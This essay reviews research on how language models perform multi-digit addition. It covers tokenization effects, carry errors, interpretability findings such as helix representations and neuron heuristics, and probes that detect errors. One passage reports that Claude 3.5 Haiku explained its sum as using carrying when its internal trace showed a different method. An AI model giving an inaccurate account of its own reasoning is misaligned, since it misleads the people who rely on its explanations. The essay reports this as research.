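Misalignment seems to depend partly on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to read three digits at a time, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to read single digits, usually shifted it by one. Tokens may also explain why GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. In 123456789, the token 789 stands for 789. In 1234567890, a 0 is left over, so the same token stands for 7,890, and the model has to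 account for the leftover digit to know the value of the earlier tokens. Long tokens may still help overall, because the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often.

A misaligned answer is some evidence that the model can add. Its first six digits are the correct start of a different sum, often with several carries in the right places. The model has added correctly but paired the wrong digits, as a pupil might after copying a number into the wrong columns.

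Bie and colleagues don't state whether the models wrote out their working before answering. They prompted the models for the answer alone, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can both reason without showing the user.

### Looking one column ahead

Close carries are a particular problem for a model that writes the leftmost digit first, since the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402 depends on the ones column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column to the right. If the two digits there add up to 8 or less, there can be no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there must be one. If they add up to 9, as 4 and 5 do, the carry depends on the next column, so the model has to guess, and half the time it will start the answer with 3.

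Baeumel and colleagues tested this on direct answers from Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small models that write one digit at a time. On sums of two three-digit numbers, the models got the first digit right 94.6% to 98.0% of the time. The researchers calculated that their rule would score 97.4%, but they treated all 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common total and comes up one time in ten, so a model that guessed whenever the tens digits added up to 9 would score about 95%. Gemma scored 97% without an example in the prompt and 98% with one. This is slightly better than the rule predicts, which suggests that Gemma made some use of the ones column.

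The researchers also built sets of 100 sums to test the rule directly, and these results are more convincing. The models had trouble with sums such as 246 + 155 = 401 and 256 + 142 = 398, where the tens digits add up to 9, whether or not the ones digits produced a carry. They did well on sums such as 252 + 163 = 415, where the tens digits alone determine the carry into the hundreds.

When a sum has more numbers, one column is less often enough to determine the carry into the next. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28, so the carry to the hundreds is 2 or 3, depending on the ones column. The same happens whenever the tens digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. The researchers calculated that their rule should get the first digit right 88% of the time with four numbers, and less often with more. They tested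 sums of up to 11 numbers. Both models' accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as predicted, though it was somewhat lower than predicted for 8 or more numbers.

Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits at a time, showed the same weakness in six-digit sums. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, it has to write 223 before it reaches the lower digits, and the 3 depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds. On such sums, the model's accuracy dropped sharply at that digit. It seems to look ahead by one digit rather than by a whole three-digit token. Baeumel and colleagues did not test larger models, which might look further ahead.

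Failing to look far enough to the right can't explain every close-carry error. In 152 + 251 = 403, the tens digits add up to 10 by themselves, so a model can tell that there is a carry without checking the ones column. With random digits, about half of close carries are like this. Bie and colleagues did not count them separately, so it is unclear whether Claude Opus 4.1 got them wrong as often as other close carries.

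### Carries that are almost too close to call

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for both kinds of close carry. They suggest that a model estimates how much all the columns to the right add up to, instead of working out carries one at a time. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, this is a tenth of the tens total plus a hundredth of the ones total, or 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, which rounds down to the correct carry of 1. If the estimate is slightly too low, say 0.98, it rounds down to 0 and the model writes 3 instead of 4.

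On this account, errors should be common when the value is close to a whole number and rare otherwise. Wen and colleagues found this pattern when they tested the small model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of a model from different stages of its training. The versions were most accurate, at 96.8% to 100%, on sums where a carry ran across every column. They were least accurate, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums that looked as if they would produce a long chain of carries but didn't. If each carry had the same risk of error, the sums with the most carries should have been the hardest. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers constructed the long chains and they were less varied than other sums, but it suggests that misleading digits cause more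 errors than the number of carries does.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products and didn't find the same clustering around whole numbers in multiplication errors, perhaps because a product involves many more overlapping carries. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, though, it kept the digit odd or even as it should be 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random wrong digits. The effect was weaker in other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, which got most of the products wrong.

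### How slips add up

Even if a model makes mistakes at random, its accuracy has to fall as sums get longer. Suppose it gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Then it gets all n close carries in a sum right with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With random digits, about a fifth of columns are close carries. If p is 1%, a 50-digit sum has about 10 of them and comes out right 0.99<sup>10</sup> of the time, or about 90%. Accuracy falls to 82% for a 100-digit sum with 20 close carries, and to 13% for a 1,000-digit sum with 200. Reducing p to 0.1% would raise the last figure to 82%.

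Bie and colleagues tested this model of errors on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which are typically about 75 digits long. For each language model, they chose the value of p that matched its overall error rate, then checked where the first mistake occurred. If mistakes are independent, the chance of getting exactly i close carries correct before the first error is p(1 − p)<sup>i</sup>. Gemma 3 27B's errors followed this formula closely. Several other language models were less likely than predicted to go wrong at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the sum.

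The formula leaves out misalignments, which can ruin a whole answer, and it can't account for GPT-5's higher accuracy at every third length. But it can still help check whether accuracy falls too steeply for slips alone to explain. GPT-3 got 80.2% of three-digit sums right. If it had made mistakes at the same rate in every column, it would have scored about 75% on four-digit sums and 69% on five-digit ones. It actually scored 25.5% and less than 10%.

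The same calculation supports Barman and colleagues. Their GPT-2 model with marked columns scored 99.5% on sums of up to six digits. At the same error rate per column, it should have scored about 98% or 99% on ten-digit sums. It scored 1.4% with three or four extra digits, so something other than the number of columns must have changed.

### Carrying out a supplied plan

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a very simple task to test how well models follow a procedure they don't have to devise. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the researchers name one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model is given both the knowledge it needs (the list) and the plan (the sequence of words), so it only has to carry out the plan. The researchers don't explain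 how to add, but all except the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn.

Even the best of the models tested this way, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect at the start.

Small differences in accuracy per step matter a great deal in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all t steps right with probability p<sup>t</sup>. This falls to one half when t = ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show in a short test, lets the model complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

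In practice, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models were influenced by their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed this by editing the record of earlier turns. When all the earlier totals were correct, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the researchers put more wrong totals into the record, the models did worse, and larger models were no less susceptible. The researchers' explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

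Something similar could happen within a single long sum, because the digits the model has already written are part of its input. Bie and colleagues noticed that models tended to make further errors as they continued a misaligned answer, which we would not expect if errors were independent.

Models could also add far more numbers in one turn when they wrote out their working. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without working, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six numbers. With it, DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Adding two 100-digit numbers takes about 100 steps, each simpler than adding a number from one of these lists, so GPT-5's errors in the test by Bie and colleagues probably come mostly from replies with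 little or no working.

These results favour the slip view for tasks like this one, because the models had everything they needed, could do each step, and failed only when they had to do many in a row. The results also fit the view that describing a procedure and carrying it out are separate abilities, but only in a weak form, since the models could do both for a while.

### Long sums in late 2026

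The leading models of late 2026 rarely make mistakes in sums of ordinary length when they reason first. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 20 sums at each of five lengths, with up to 32,768 tokens for their reasoning and answer. The table shows the scores out of 20 at each length for seven of these models.

| Model, with reasoning on | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
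|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Some of the low scores have little to do with arithmetic. Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens on 9 of the 13 sums it got wrong, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out on 17 of the 1,000-digit sums. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made errors, they finished well within the token limit but gave totals that looked just like their correct ones. Some of these totals had a single wrong digit, while another had 637 wrong digits.

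Claude Opus 5.5 got four of the 100 sums wrong. The 100 sums had 28,800 columns in all, so it failed about once every 7,200 columns. If those failures were random, it should get 96% of 300-digit sums and 87% of 1,000-digit sums right. It got 95% and 85%. With only four errors, this is a rough check, but the decline is about what random errors would produce.

Mohsenvand's system shows that errors don't have to grow with length. It uses Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that got none of the 100 sums right on its own. After extra training, the model receives two digits and a carry, one column at a time, and gives their total. Ordinary software writes down the result and moves to the next column. There are only 242 possible inputs, counting blanks, and Mohsenvand checked them all. Because the model's answer depends only on these inputs, the system will add numbers of any length correctly as long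 as the software works correctly.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, given ten examples and writing no steps, got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right. It got all of them right when the text before the answer also included the numbers from 1 to 100, which are irrelevant to the problem. Multiplying two four-digit numbers is much harder than adding them, so GPT-5.5 can do a good deal of arithmetic without writing out steps. But the answers have at most eight digits, so we can't infer much from this about how well it adds 50-digit numbers directly.

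Small models still do badly at direct addition. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), a small Qwen2.5 model got 63.5% of sums right on numbers of 1 to 12 digits, and it did worse as the numbers got longer. The researchers then had an AI agent write a method of addition directly into the parameters of two such models. In all ten attempts, the altered model got all 3,000 new sums right, including sums of 30-digit numbers, although the agent could run it only on numbers of up to 12 digits.

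The unaltered model's errors on 30-digit sums can't be due only to a lack of room to write out its working, because a network of the same kind can add such numbers exactly without writing anything out. The errors must also come from what the model learned in training.

### A noisy rule or a missing one

Suppose a model answers 302 to 147 + 255, instead of 402. It might have worked out that the ones column affects the hundreds but lost the carry this time. Or it might never use the ones column when it writes the hundreds digit, in which case it is missing part of the addition rule.

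Errors scattered over the columns could be independent slips or systematic mistakes, because the sums in the test by Bie and colleagues were random and so the difficult columns were scattered too. A model that always ignored everything beyond the next column would go wrong wherever the digits added up to 9 and a carry came in from the right. These errors would be systematic, but they would fall at irregular intervals and look much like independent slips. The model would get about 40% of random 20-digit sums right and fewer than 1% of 100-digit ones.

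A model like that would answer 302 every time, so giving it the same sum again would expose the problem. But a model that guesses when the digits add up to 9, as Baeumel and colleagues propose, would sometimes answer 402 and sometimes 302. Its errors would look like slips, as they did with the children who improvised, even though it lacked a step.

A better test would compare 147 + 255, which is 402, with 142 + 255, which is 397. The two sums differ only in the ones column, which determines whether the answer starts with 4 or 3. If a model starts with 4 equally often in both sums over many attempts, the ones column doesn't affect its choice. If it starts with 4 much more often in the first, it is using the ones column, even if unreliably.

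Longer carry chains would be a further test. In 14,447 + 25,555 = 40,002, the carry from the ones column passes through three columns whose digits add up to 9. If the 7 becomes a 2, the answer is 39,997. A system that passes carries exactly from one column to the next can do this as easily as any other five-digit sum. A system that estimates the carry as Wen and colleagues describe would have to distinguish 1.0002 from 0.9997. Even if it usually got 147 + 255 right, it would have to guess once the chain was long enough. Its errors would come from random noise, but it still wouldn't have a procedure that works for numbers of any length.

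GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each got all 20 of the 100-digit sums right with reasoning on, which rules out a one-column lookahead in that setting. Their rare errors on longer sums could be slips or could be caused by the particular numbers. Running the same sums again would help to tell which, but Mohsenvand gave each sum to each model only once.

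## How models add internally

Researchers often can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether a model lost a carry or never computed it. If they have access to the model's parameters, they can look inside the network for the steps that led to the answer, but they have to infer those steps from billions of unlabeled numbers.

### Finding a mechanism

One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues trained probes to read the incoming carry for each digit. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, so changing that information might not change the model's answer.

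Researchers find out what the network uses by changing something inside it and watching the output. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used a method called activation patching. They ran a model on one problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded its internal activity. They then gave it another, such as 226 − 68, and overwrote the activity of a single component with the recording. If this makes the model more likely to answer 38 and less likely to answer 158, that component carries information the answer depends on. A simpler test, ablation, switches a component off by setting its activity to zero or to its average.

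These tests can mislead too. If two components do the same job, switching off one may change nothing. A large enough change can also push the network into a state that never occurs naturally. The results are most convincing when researchers predict which answers will change and how.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers. Single neurons, the smallest working parts of a network, usually take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate Haiku using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable thing. They mapped which features influenced which on a given prompt, then tested the map by changing those features in Haiku itself.

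For 36 + 59, researchers found two main parallel paths. The first estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a total near 92. The second deals only with last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate something like an entry in a memorised table, which activates a feature for totals ending in 5. The model answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

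Neither path carries a 1. The estimate replaces the carry, and it can be quite rough. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is closer to the right answer than to any other number with that last digit. An estimate of 89 would have led to 85, the same answer a person would get by forgetting to carry the 1.

Anthropic's researchers checked the map by suppressing parts of it. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model output 91. The map was better at predicting which part of the answer would change than what the new digit would be.

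Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But when they traced how the model produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They say the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its way of adding emerged separately as training adjusted its parameters.

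This is good evidence that explaining and calculating are separate abilities, at least for direct answers. But the model got the sum right and described a correct way to add, and its only mistake was saying it had used that method.

The table entry for 6 and 9 also appeared in texts that contain no sums. One was a table of astronomical observations with start and end times. The earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest had begun at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the entry supplies the last digit.

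In the list of references, the model had to recognise that the situation called for addition, find the two numbers, one of which was not on the page, and apply the same table entry. Merely having memorised "36 + 59 = 95" would not have helped. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognises that it needs to add. They also warn that their method gives a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, that they chose their examples from the successes, and that even these show a small part of what the model does.

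### Numbers as positions on circles

Other researchers began by studying how a network represents numbers. Many models represent them as points on circles as well as along a line, like the marks on a ruler. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on a circle with ten positions, because each leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 10. A circle with two positions separates even numbers from odd ones.

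Circles are convenient for addition because you can add a number by turning. On a clock face, six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, and the hand passes 12 without any special step. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small network trained on clock-style addition had learned to add by rotation, a method later called the "Clock". Another team soon found small networks that did the same task by a different method, which they called the "Pizza".

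Those networks did nothing else, but in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for the Clock in three ordinary language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

They found that the models represented a number with four circles, of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and a straight line for its size. A circle combined with a line makes a spiral like a spring, so they call the whole shape a "helix". On a circle of period T, the number a has the coordinates cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T). Each circle uses two values and the line uses one, so the helix describes each number with nine values, compared with 4,096 in GPT-J's full internal state.

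In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, works through 6 + 8 on the three smallest circles. The table also includes the fourth circle.

| Circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Period 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

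The three small circles narrow the answer down to 4, 14, 24 and so on, and the large one selects 14. In principle the large circle could identify any total below 100 by itself, but 13, 14 and 15 are so close together on it that a little noise could turn one into another. On the circle of period 2, 14 is directly opposite 13 and 15. As in Claude's method, the network gets the last digit from a precise signal and the rest from one that can be rough.

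To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the right one. Copying all the activity for that number at the most effective layer raised GPT-J's score for the correct answer by 8.34. Copying only the nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, while an ordinary nine-term polynomial curve raised it by only 3.09. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing everything the network held about the number.

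Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Attention copies the two numbers to the position of the equals sign, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the total, and later layers turn that into an answer. It is still unknown how the middle layers combine the two numbers. The researchers suspect that these layers use trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they could not isolate this calculation. The helix for the total also explained less of what happened in Llama, which was the best of the three models at addition and probably uses other methods as well.

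The same study shows that the cause of an error is easy to misread from the answer alone. When GPT-J's wrong answer was a number, it was 10 too low 46% of the time and 10 too high 28% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last stage, where the network raises the scores of all nearby numbers with the correct last digit and tends to favour the smaller ones. Answers that are 10 too low look like forgotten carries, but the ones digits were not significantly more likely to produce a carry in those cases than in others.

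GPT-J also represents numbers differently from 100 onwards, with a sharp break between 99 and 100 along the main direction in which its representations vary. This is a reason to test its addition on both sides of 100, though it doesn't prove that the model adds larger numbers differently.

### Digits on circles of their own

In models that read 375 as one token, the input doesn't show that the number is made of the digits 3, 7 and 5. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found that Llama 3 8B still seems to represent each digit on a separate circle. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. If its errors came only from a slightly inaccurate estimate of the total, near misses such as 834 should be the most common.

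Researchers trained circular probes on most of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the rest. The probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, which processes numbers one digit at a time. Probes for the number as a whole succeeded less than 1% of the time, and probes for digits in most other bases rarely exceeded 20%.

The causal test gave a weaker result. Levy and Geva had Llama solve sums such as 375 + 0 and turned one digit halfway round its circle inside the network. Turning the 7 should change it to a 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number only 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, but this is far above the 0.1% expected by chance, and about half the answers were close. So the digit circles influence the answer, but the model must also hold the number in another form, or have already passed it on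 by the layer where they made the change.

Circular patterns alone are even weaker evidence about addition. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in many kinds of language model, and even in classical word embeddings, which do no arithmetic. In some of these systems, the pattern is present but a simple classifier can't read the remainders from it. Ordinary text seems enough to produce the pattern, so finding it in a model is only a first step towards showing how the model adds.

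### One method or many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia, along with two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. They found that about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers of Llama 3 8B were enough for it to answer correctly. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of many answers, and the correct answer usually ends up with the highest score.

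They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these and tested the types by switching them off. If a type helps only when the first number is even, removing it should mainly hurt those problems. Removals generally had this effect, though accuracy on the affected problems fell by only 29 points on average, from 95%, because other neurons still supported the right answer. In a second test, the researchers used a problem and its answer to predict which neurons would matter, then removed those. This did far more damage than removing the same number of other important neurons.

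Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorised answers. They also found that problems the model got wrong had, if anything, more relevant neurons than those it got right, but together these neurons gave slightly less support to the correct answer.

An error of this kind is hard to classify as a slip or a systematic error. No step is missing, and the correct answer scores only slightly below a wrong one. But the same prompt always produces the same scores, so the error will tend to recur, even though the model may get a similar sum right.

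The bag of heuristics and the helix partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to even totals is a small rule of thumb on its own and also part of the period-2 circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such circles play a part but think they don't account for other kinds of rule, such as the one for answers between 150 and 180. They also acknowledge that their own categories depend on patterns that people can recognise.

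If each rule developed separately to handle its own kind of problem, we would expect different problems to use different rules, with gaps between them. Nikankin and colleagues found some support for this, since roughly 45% of the important neurons for each of the four basic operations were unique to that operation. If the parts instead belong to one mechanism for adding, that mechanism should also operate when the question contains no plus sign.

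### August plus six months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve and could have found the answer by moving six places around it.

The researchers established this by patching in both directions. When they put the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they put the result of the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Questions whose answer is March gave different numbers depending on whether the total was 3 or 15, so the model had not yet reduced the total to a month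 at that point. Patching between sums and questions about weekdays or times of day also worked, though less reliably in some cases.

The answer of 114 makes sense if the model stores the total on circles with periods up to 100, because 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Sums about months and days are always small, so they can be done without representing the hundreds.

The model does much of its addition with 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward part. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping those 28 and switching off all the others in that part of the layer cut it only to 86%. The neurons divide into groups, each working on a circle of a particular period. One neuron from the period-10 group responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June, and seventeen hours after 16:00.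 Two others track whether the total is odd or even, and without them the model is more likely to answer with the month just before or after the right one.

In the final experiment, the researchers steered the model by setting the circles to a new total. For "four months after March", the total is 7 and the answer is July, so setting the circles to 6 should produce June. Such changes generally produced the intended answer in all the tasks. The circles came from probes trained only on ordinary sums, so their effect on months and weekdays is good evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

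However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size. This shows that the circles can control the answer when they are strong enough to outweigh everything else, but not that they control it by themselves at their normal strength. Goodfire, where the research was done, accepts that the account is incomplete for this reason. Feucht and colleagues also don't know how the model turns 14 into February, and they studied only one model, Llama. It could not do the same calculation when they asked for it as explicit clock arithmetic, with remainders after division by 12, so it apparently can't use its calendar mechanism to answer a direct question about the underlying mathematics.

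### Small networks that add exactly

None of these studies found a language model adding column by column. Networks trained only to add can learn to add this way, and researchers have identified their procedure in detail.

The network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) had a single layer and handled each digit in a separate stream. It carried into a column only if the digits in the next column to the right added up to 10 or more by themselves. It was right about 99% of the time but failed when a carry had to pass through several columns. For 555 + 446, which is 1,001, it gave 901. The tens digits add up to 9, so the network didn't carry into the hundreds, even though the carry from the ones column brought the tens to 10.

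In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 networks, most with two or three layers, to add, subtract or do both on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. The best 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. A network trained on only a small fraction of the possible problems can't reach that accuracy by memorizing answers.

The procedure they found determines carries that the lookahead rule of Baeumel and colleagues would leave to a guess. When the digits in a column add up to 9, the network marks the column as uncertain and uses the next column to the right to resolve it, and the one after that if necessary. The ones column is never uncertain because it has no incoming carry. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are both uncertain, but the ones add up to 13. The ones therefore carry into the tens, which then carry into the hundreds,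 which also carry. The network can therefore write 1,003 correctly, starting with the leftmost digit.

This gives the same result as long addition, but it lets the network work out the leftmost carry before it writes anything. Quirke and colleagues tested the account by altering only the carry that decided a digit, which changed that digit and no others. In a network for five-digit numbers, they also kept only the 48 of 152 parts that were on their map and replaced the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 parts chosen at random.

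Much of the improvement came from changing the training data. The first networks failed on long chains of carries, which are very rare in random sums, so the researchers added many more of them. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that large language models lack a procedure for such chains because their training never required one. This is plausible, since getting a chain of ten carries right does little to improve a model's predictions of ordinary text. The same study found that a small network trained on multiplication did form an explicit representation of the carry once the researchers put spaces between the digits.

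Quirke and colleagues don't claim that large models work this way, and they cite the Claude study as evidence that those models don't. They also trained each network for numbers of a particular length, so even a perfect score on 15-digit numbers wouldn't show that the network could add 16-digit numbers.

### Whether rough methods can add up to a rule

Some models may add by combining an estimate with a table of last digits. These parts are rough, but together they can give exact answers, so their roughness is no reason to deny that such a model has the addition rule. Millière and Rathkopf's warning against dismissing unfamiliar methods also applies here.

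The best reason to think that language models know simple arithmetic is that they reuse the same mechanism across contexts. Claude uses the same table entry for sums, observation times and journal dates, and Llama uses the same neurons for numbers, months and weekdays. Both can therefore recognise that a situation calls for addition and apply one mechanism to it, which we would not expect from a collection of memorised sums. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a circuit as general as Llama's gives us a reason to trust the model on sums nobody has tried, as long as the model keeps using the circuit and the circuit keeps controlling the answer. The circuit reaches a single result by combining parts that are each ambiguous alone.

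The best reason to say no is that these mechanisms have a limited range. The studies of Claude and Llama 3.1 8B used sums with numbers up to about 100, and Nikankin and colleagues stayed below about 1,000. The method found in Claude would not work unchanged for longer numbers, because to add two six-digit numbers from an estimate and a last digit, the model would have to estimate a total in the hundreds of thousands to within 5. Llama's circles have periods of up to 100, so they can't distinguish 14 from 114. To apply the addition rule to longer numbers, a model would have to add one group of digits at a time and pass the carry from each group to the next.

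Nobody has yet found this step in a large language model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* argues that no known circuit in these models changes a digit of the answer, updates the carry to match and leaves everything else intact, so its authors doubt that the models really rely on the published circuits. In the journal experiment, for example, changing 1995 to 1998 left the tens digit unchanged. In the steering experiment, the researchers set the new total themselves, so the network had no carry to work out.

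The objection is less convincing for small sums, though it still applies to numbers that span several tokens. When Feucht and colleagues replaced April with October in a question about which month comes two months later, Llama almost always answered "December", correctly changing its total from 6 to 12.

On this evidence, Llama 3.1 8B has a general method for adding small numbers, but nobody has shown that it has the addition rule when it answers directly. Writing out the steps makes the internal task easier, because the model only has to add one column at a time, which the mechanisms in Claude and Llama can easily do. Claude said it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, which was not how it had reached the answer, but carrying is a sound method for a model that writes down each step.

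## Whether the right answer is inside the model when it gives a wrong one

Suppose a pupil works out 147 + 255 on scrap paper, gets 402, and copies it onto the answer sheet as 302. A teacher who finds the scrap paper won't conclude that the pupil can't add. Similarly, if researchers found 402 inside a language model that had just answered 302, this would be a clear case of a model that knows something but doesn't use it reliably. It would place the error in the writing of the answer rather than the arithmetic, though it wouldn't prove that the model has the addition rule.

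### Reading the true sum

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for correct totals inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. They gave it sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The model got 3,329 of about 320,000 sums wrong, or roughly 1%. All but one of these errors had the wrong hundreds digit, so the researchers focused on that digit, which the model writes first.

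Researchers picked 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong, and recorded its internal state at the equals sign, just before it answered. At each layer, they trained some probes to read the digit the model was about to write and others to read the hundreds digit of the true sum. They used 70% of the sums for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy rose from layer to layer, and in the last few layers the best probes of both kinds were right more than 90% of the time.

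Half the model's answers were wrong, so a probe that read only the model's own digit would have matched the true digit about half the time. A probe that scored over 90% must have found the true digit in more than 80% of the cases where the model wrote a wrong one, even if it made no mistakes on the rest.

Sun and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's digit would be right. Most were over 90% accurate, and some came close to 95%. The results were similar for subtraction, for numbers of up to five digits, and for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model.

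The probes would be less useful on ordinary sums, where errors are rare. In 10,000 such sums, Gemma would make about 100 mistakes. A detector that was right 95% of the time, on correct and incorrect answers alike, would catch 95 of those mistakes but also flag 495 correct answers. A probe that found the true digit 90% or 95% of the time would be much less reliable than the model.

The error detectors also worked on word problems. The researchers took school problems that need only addition, put in new three-digit numbers, and told the model to write each step as an equation. Detectors trained only on bare sums classified these steps correctly about 85% of the time. When the model could write its steps in any form, the best detector was still correct 72% of the time.

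Sun and colleagues used a detector to decide when to ask the model to redo a step. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best wording of the request, the model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and changed none of the correct ones. The experiment is a poor test of whether the errors were slips, because the wrong total was still in the text and may have influenced the second attempt.

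### Whether the probe does the adding

A probe learns from examples, so it might learn to add. A complex enough probe could compute 402 from any internal state that contained both 147 and 255, even if the model had never added them.

To check whether the probes for the true sum were doing the addition themselves, the researchers trained other probes to read the digits of the two numbers at layer 5. These were right 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the digit. If the probes for the true sum had been adding the numbers, they should have succeeded at layer 5 too, but they became accurate only at much later layers. One of the successful probes also has little capacity for calculation, because it only reads a digit from its position on a circle.

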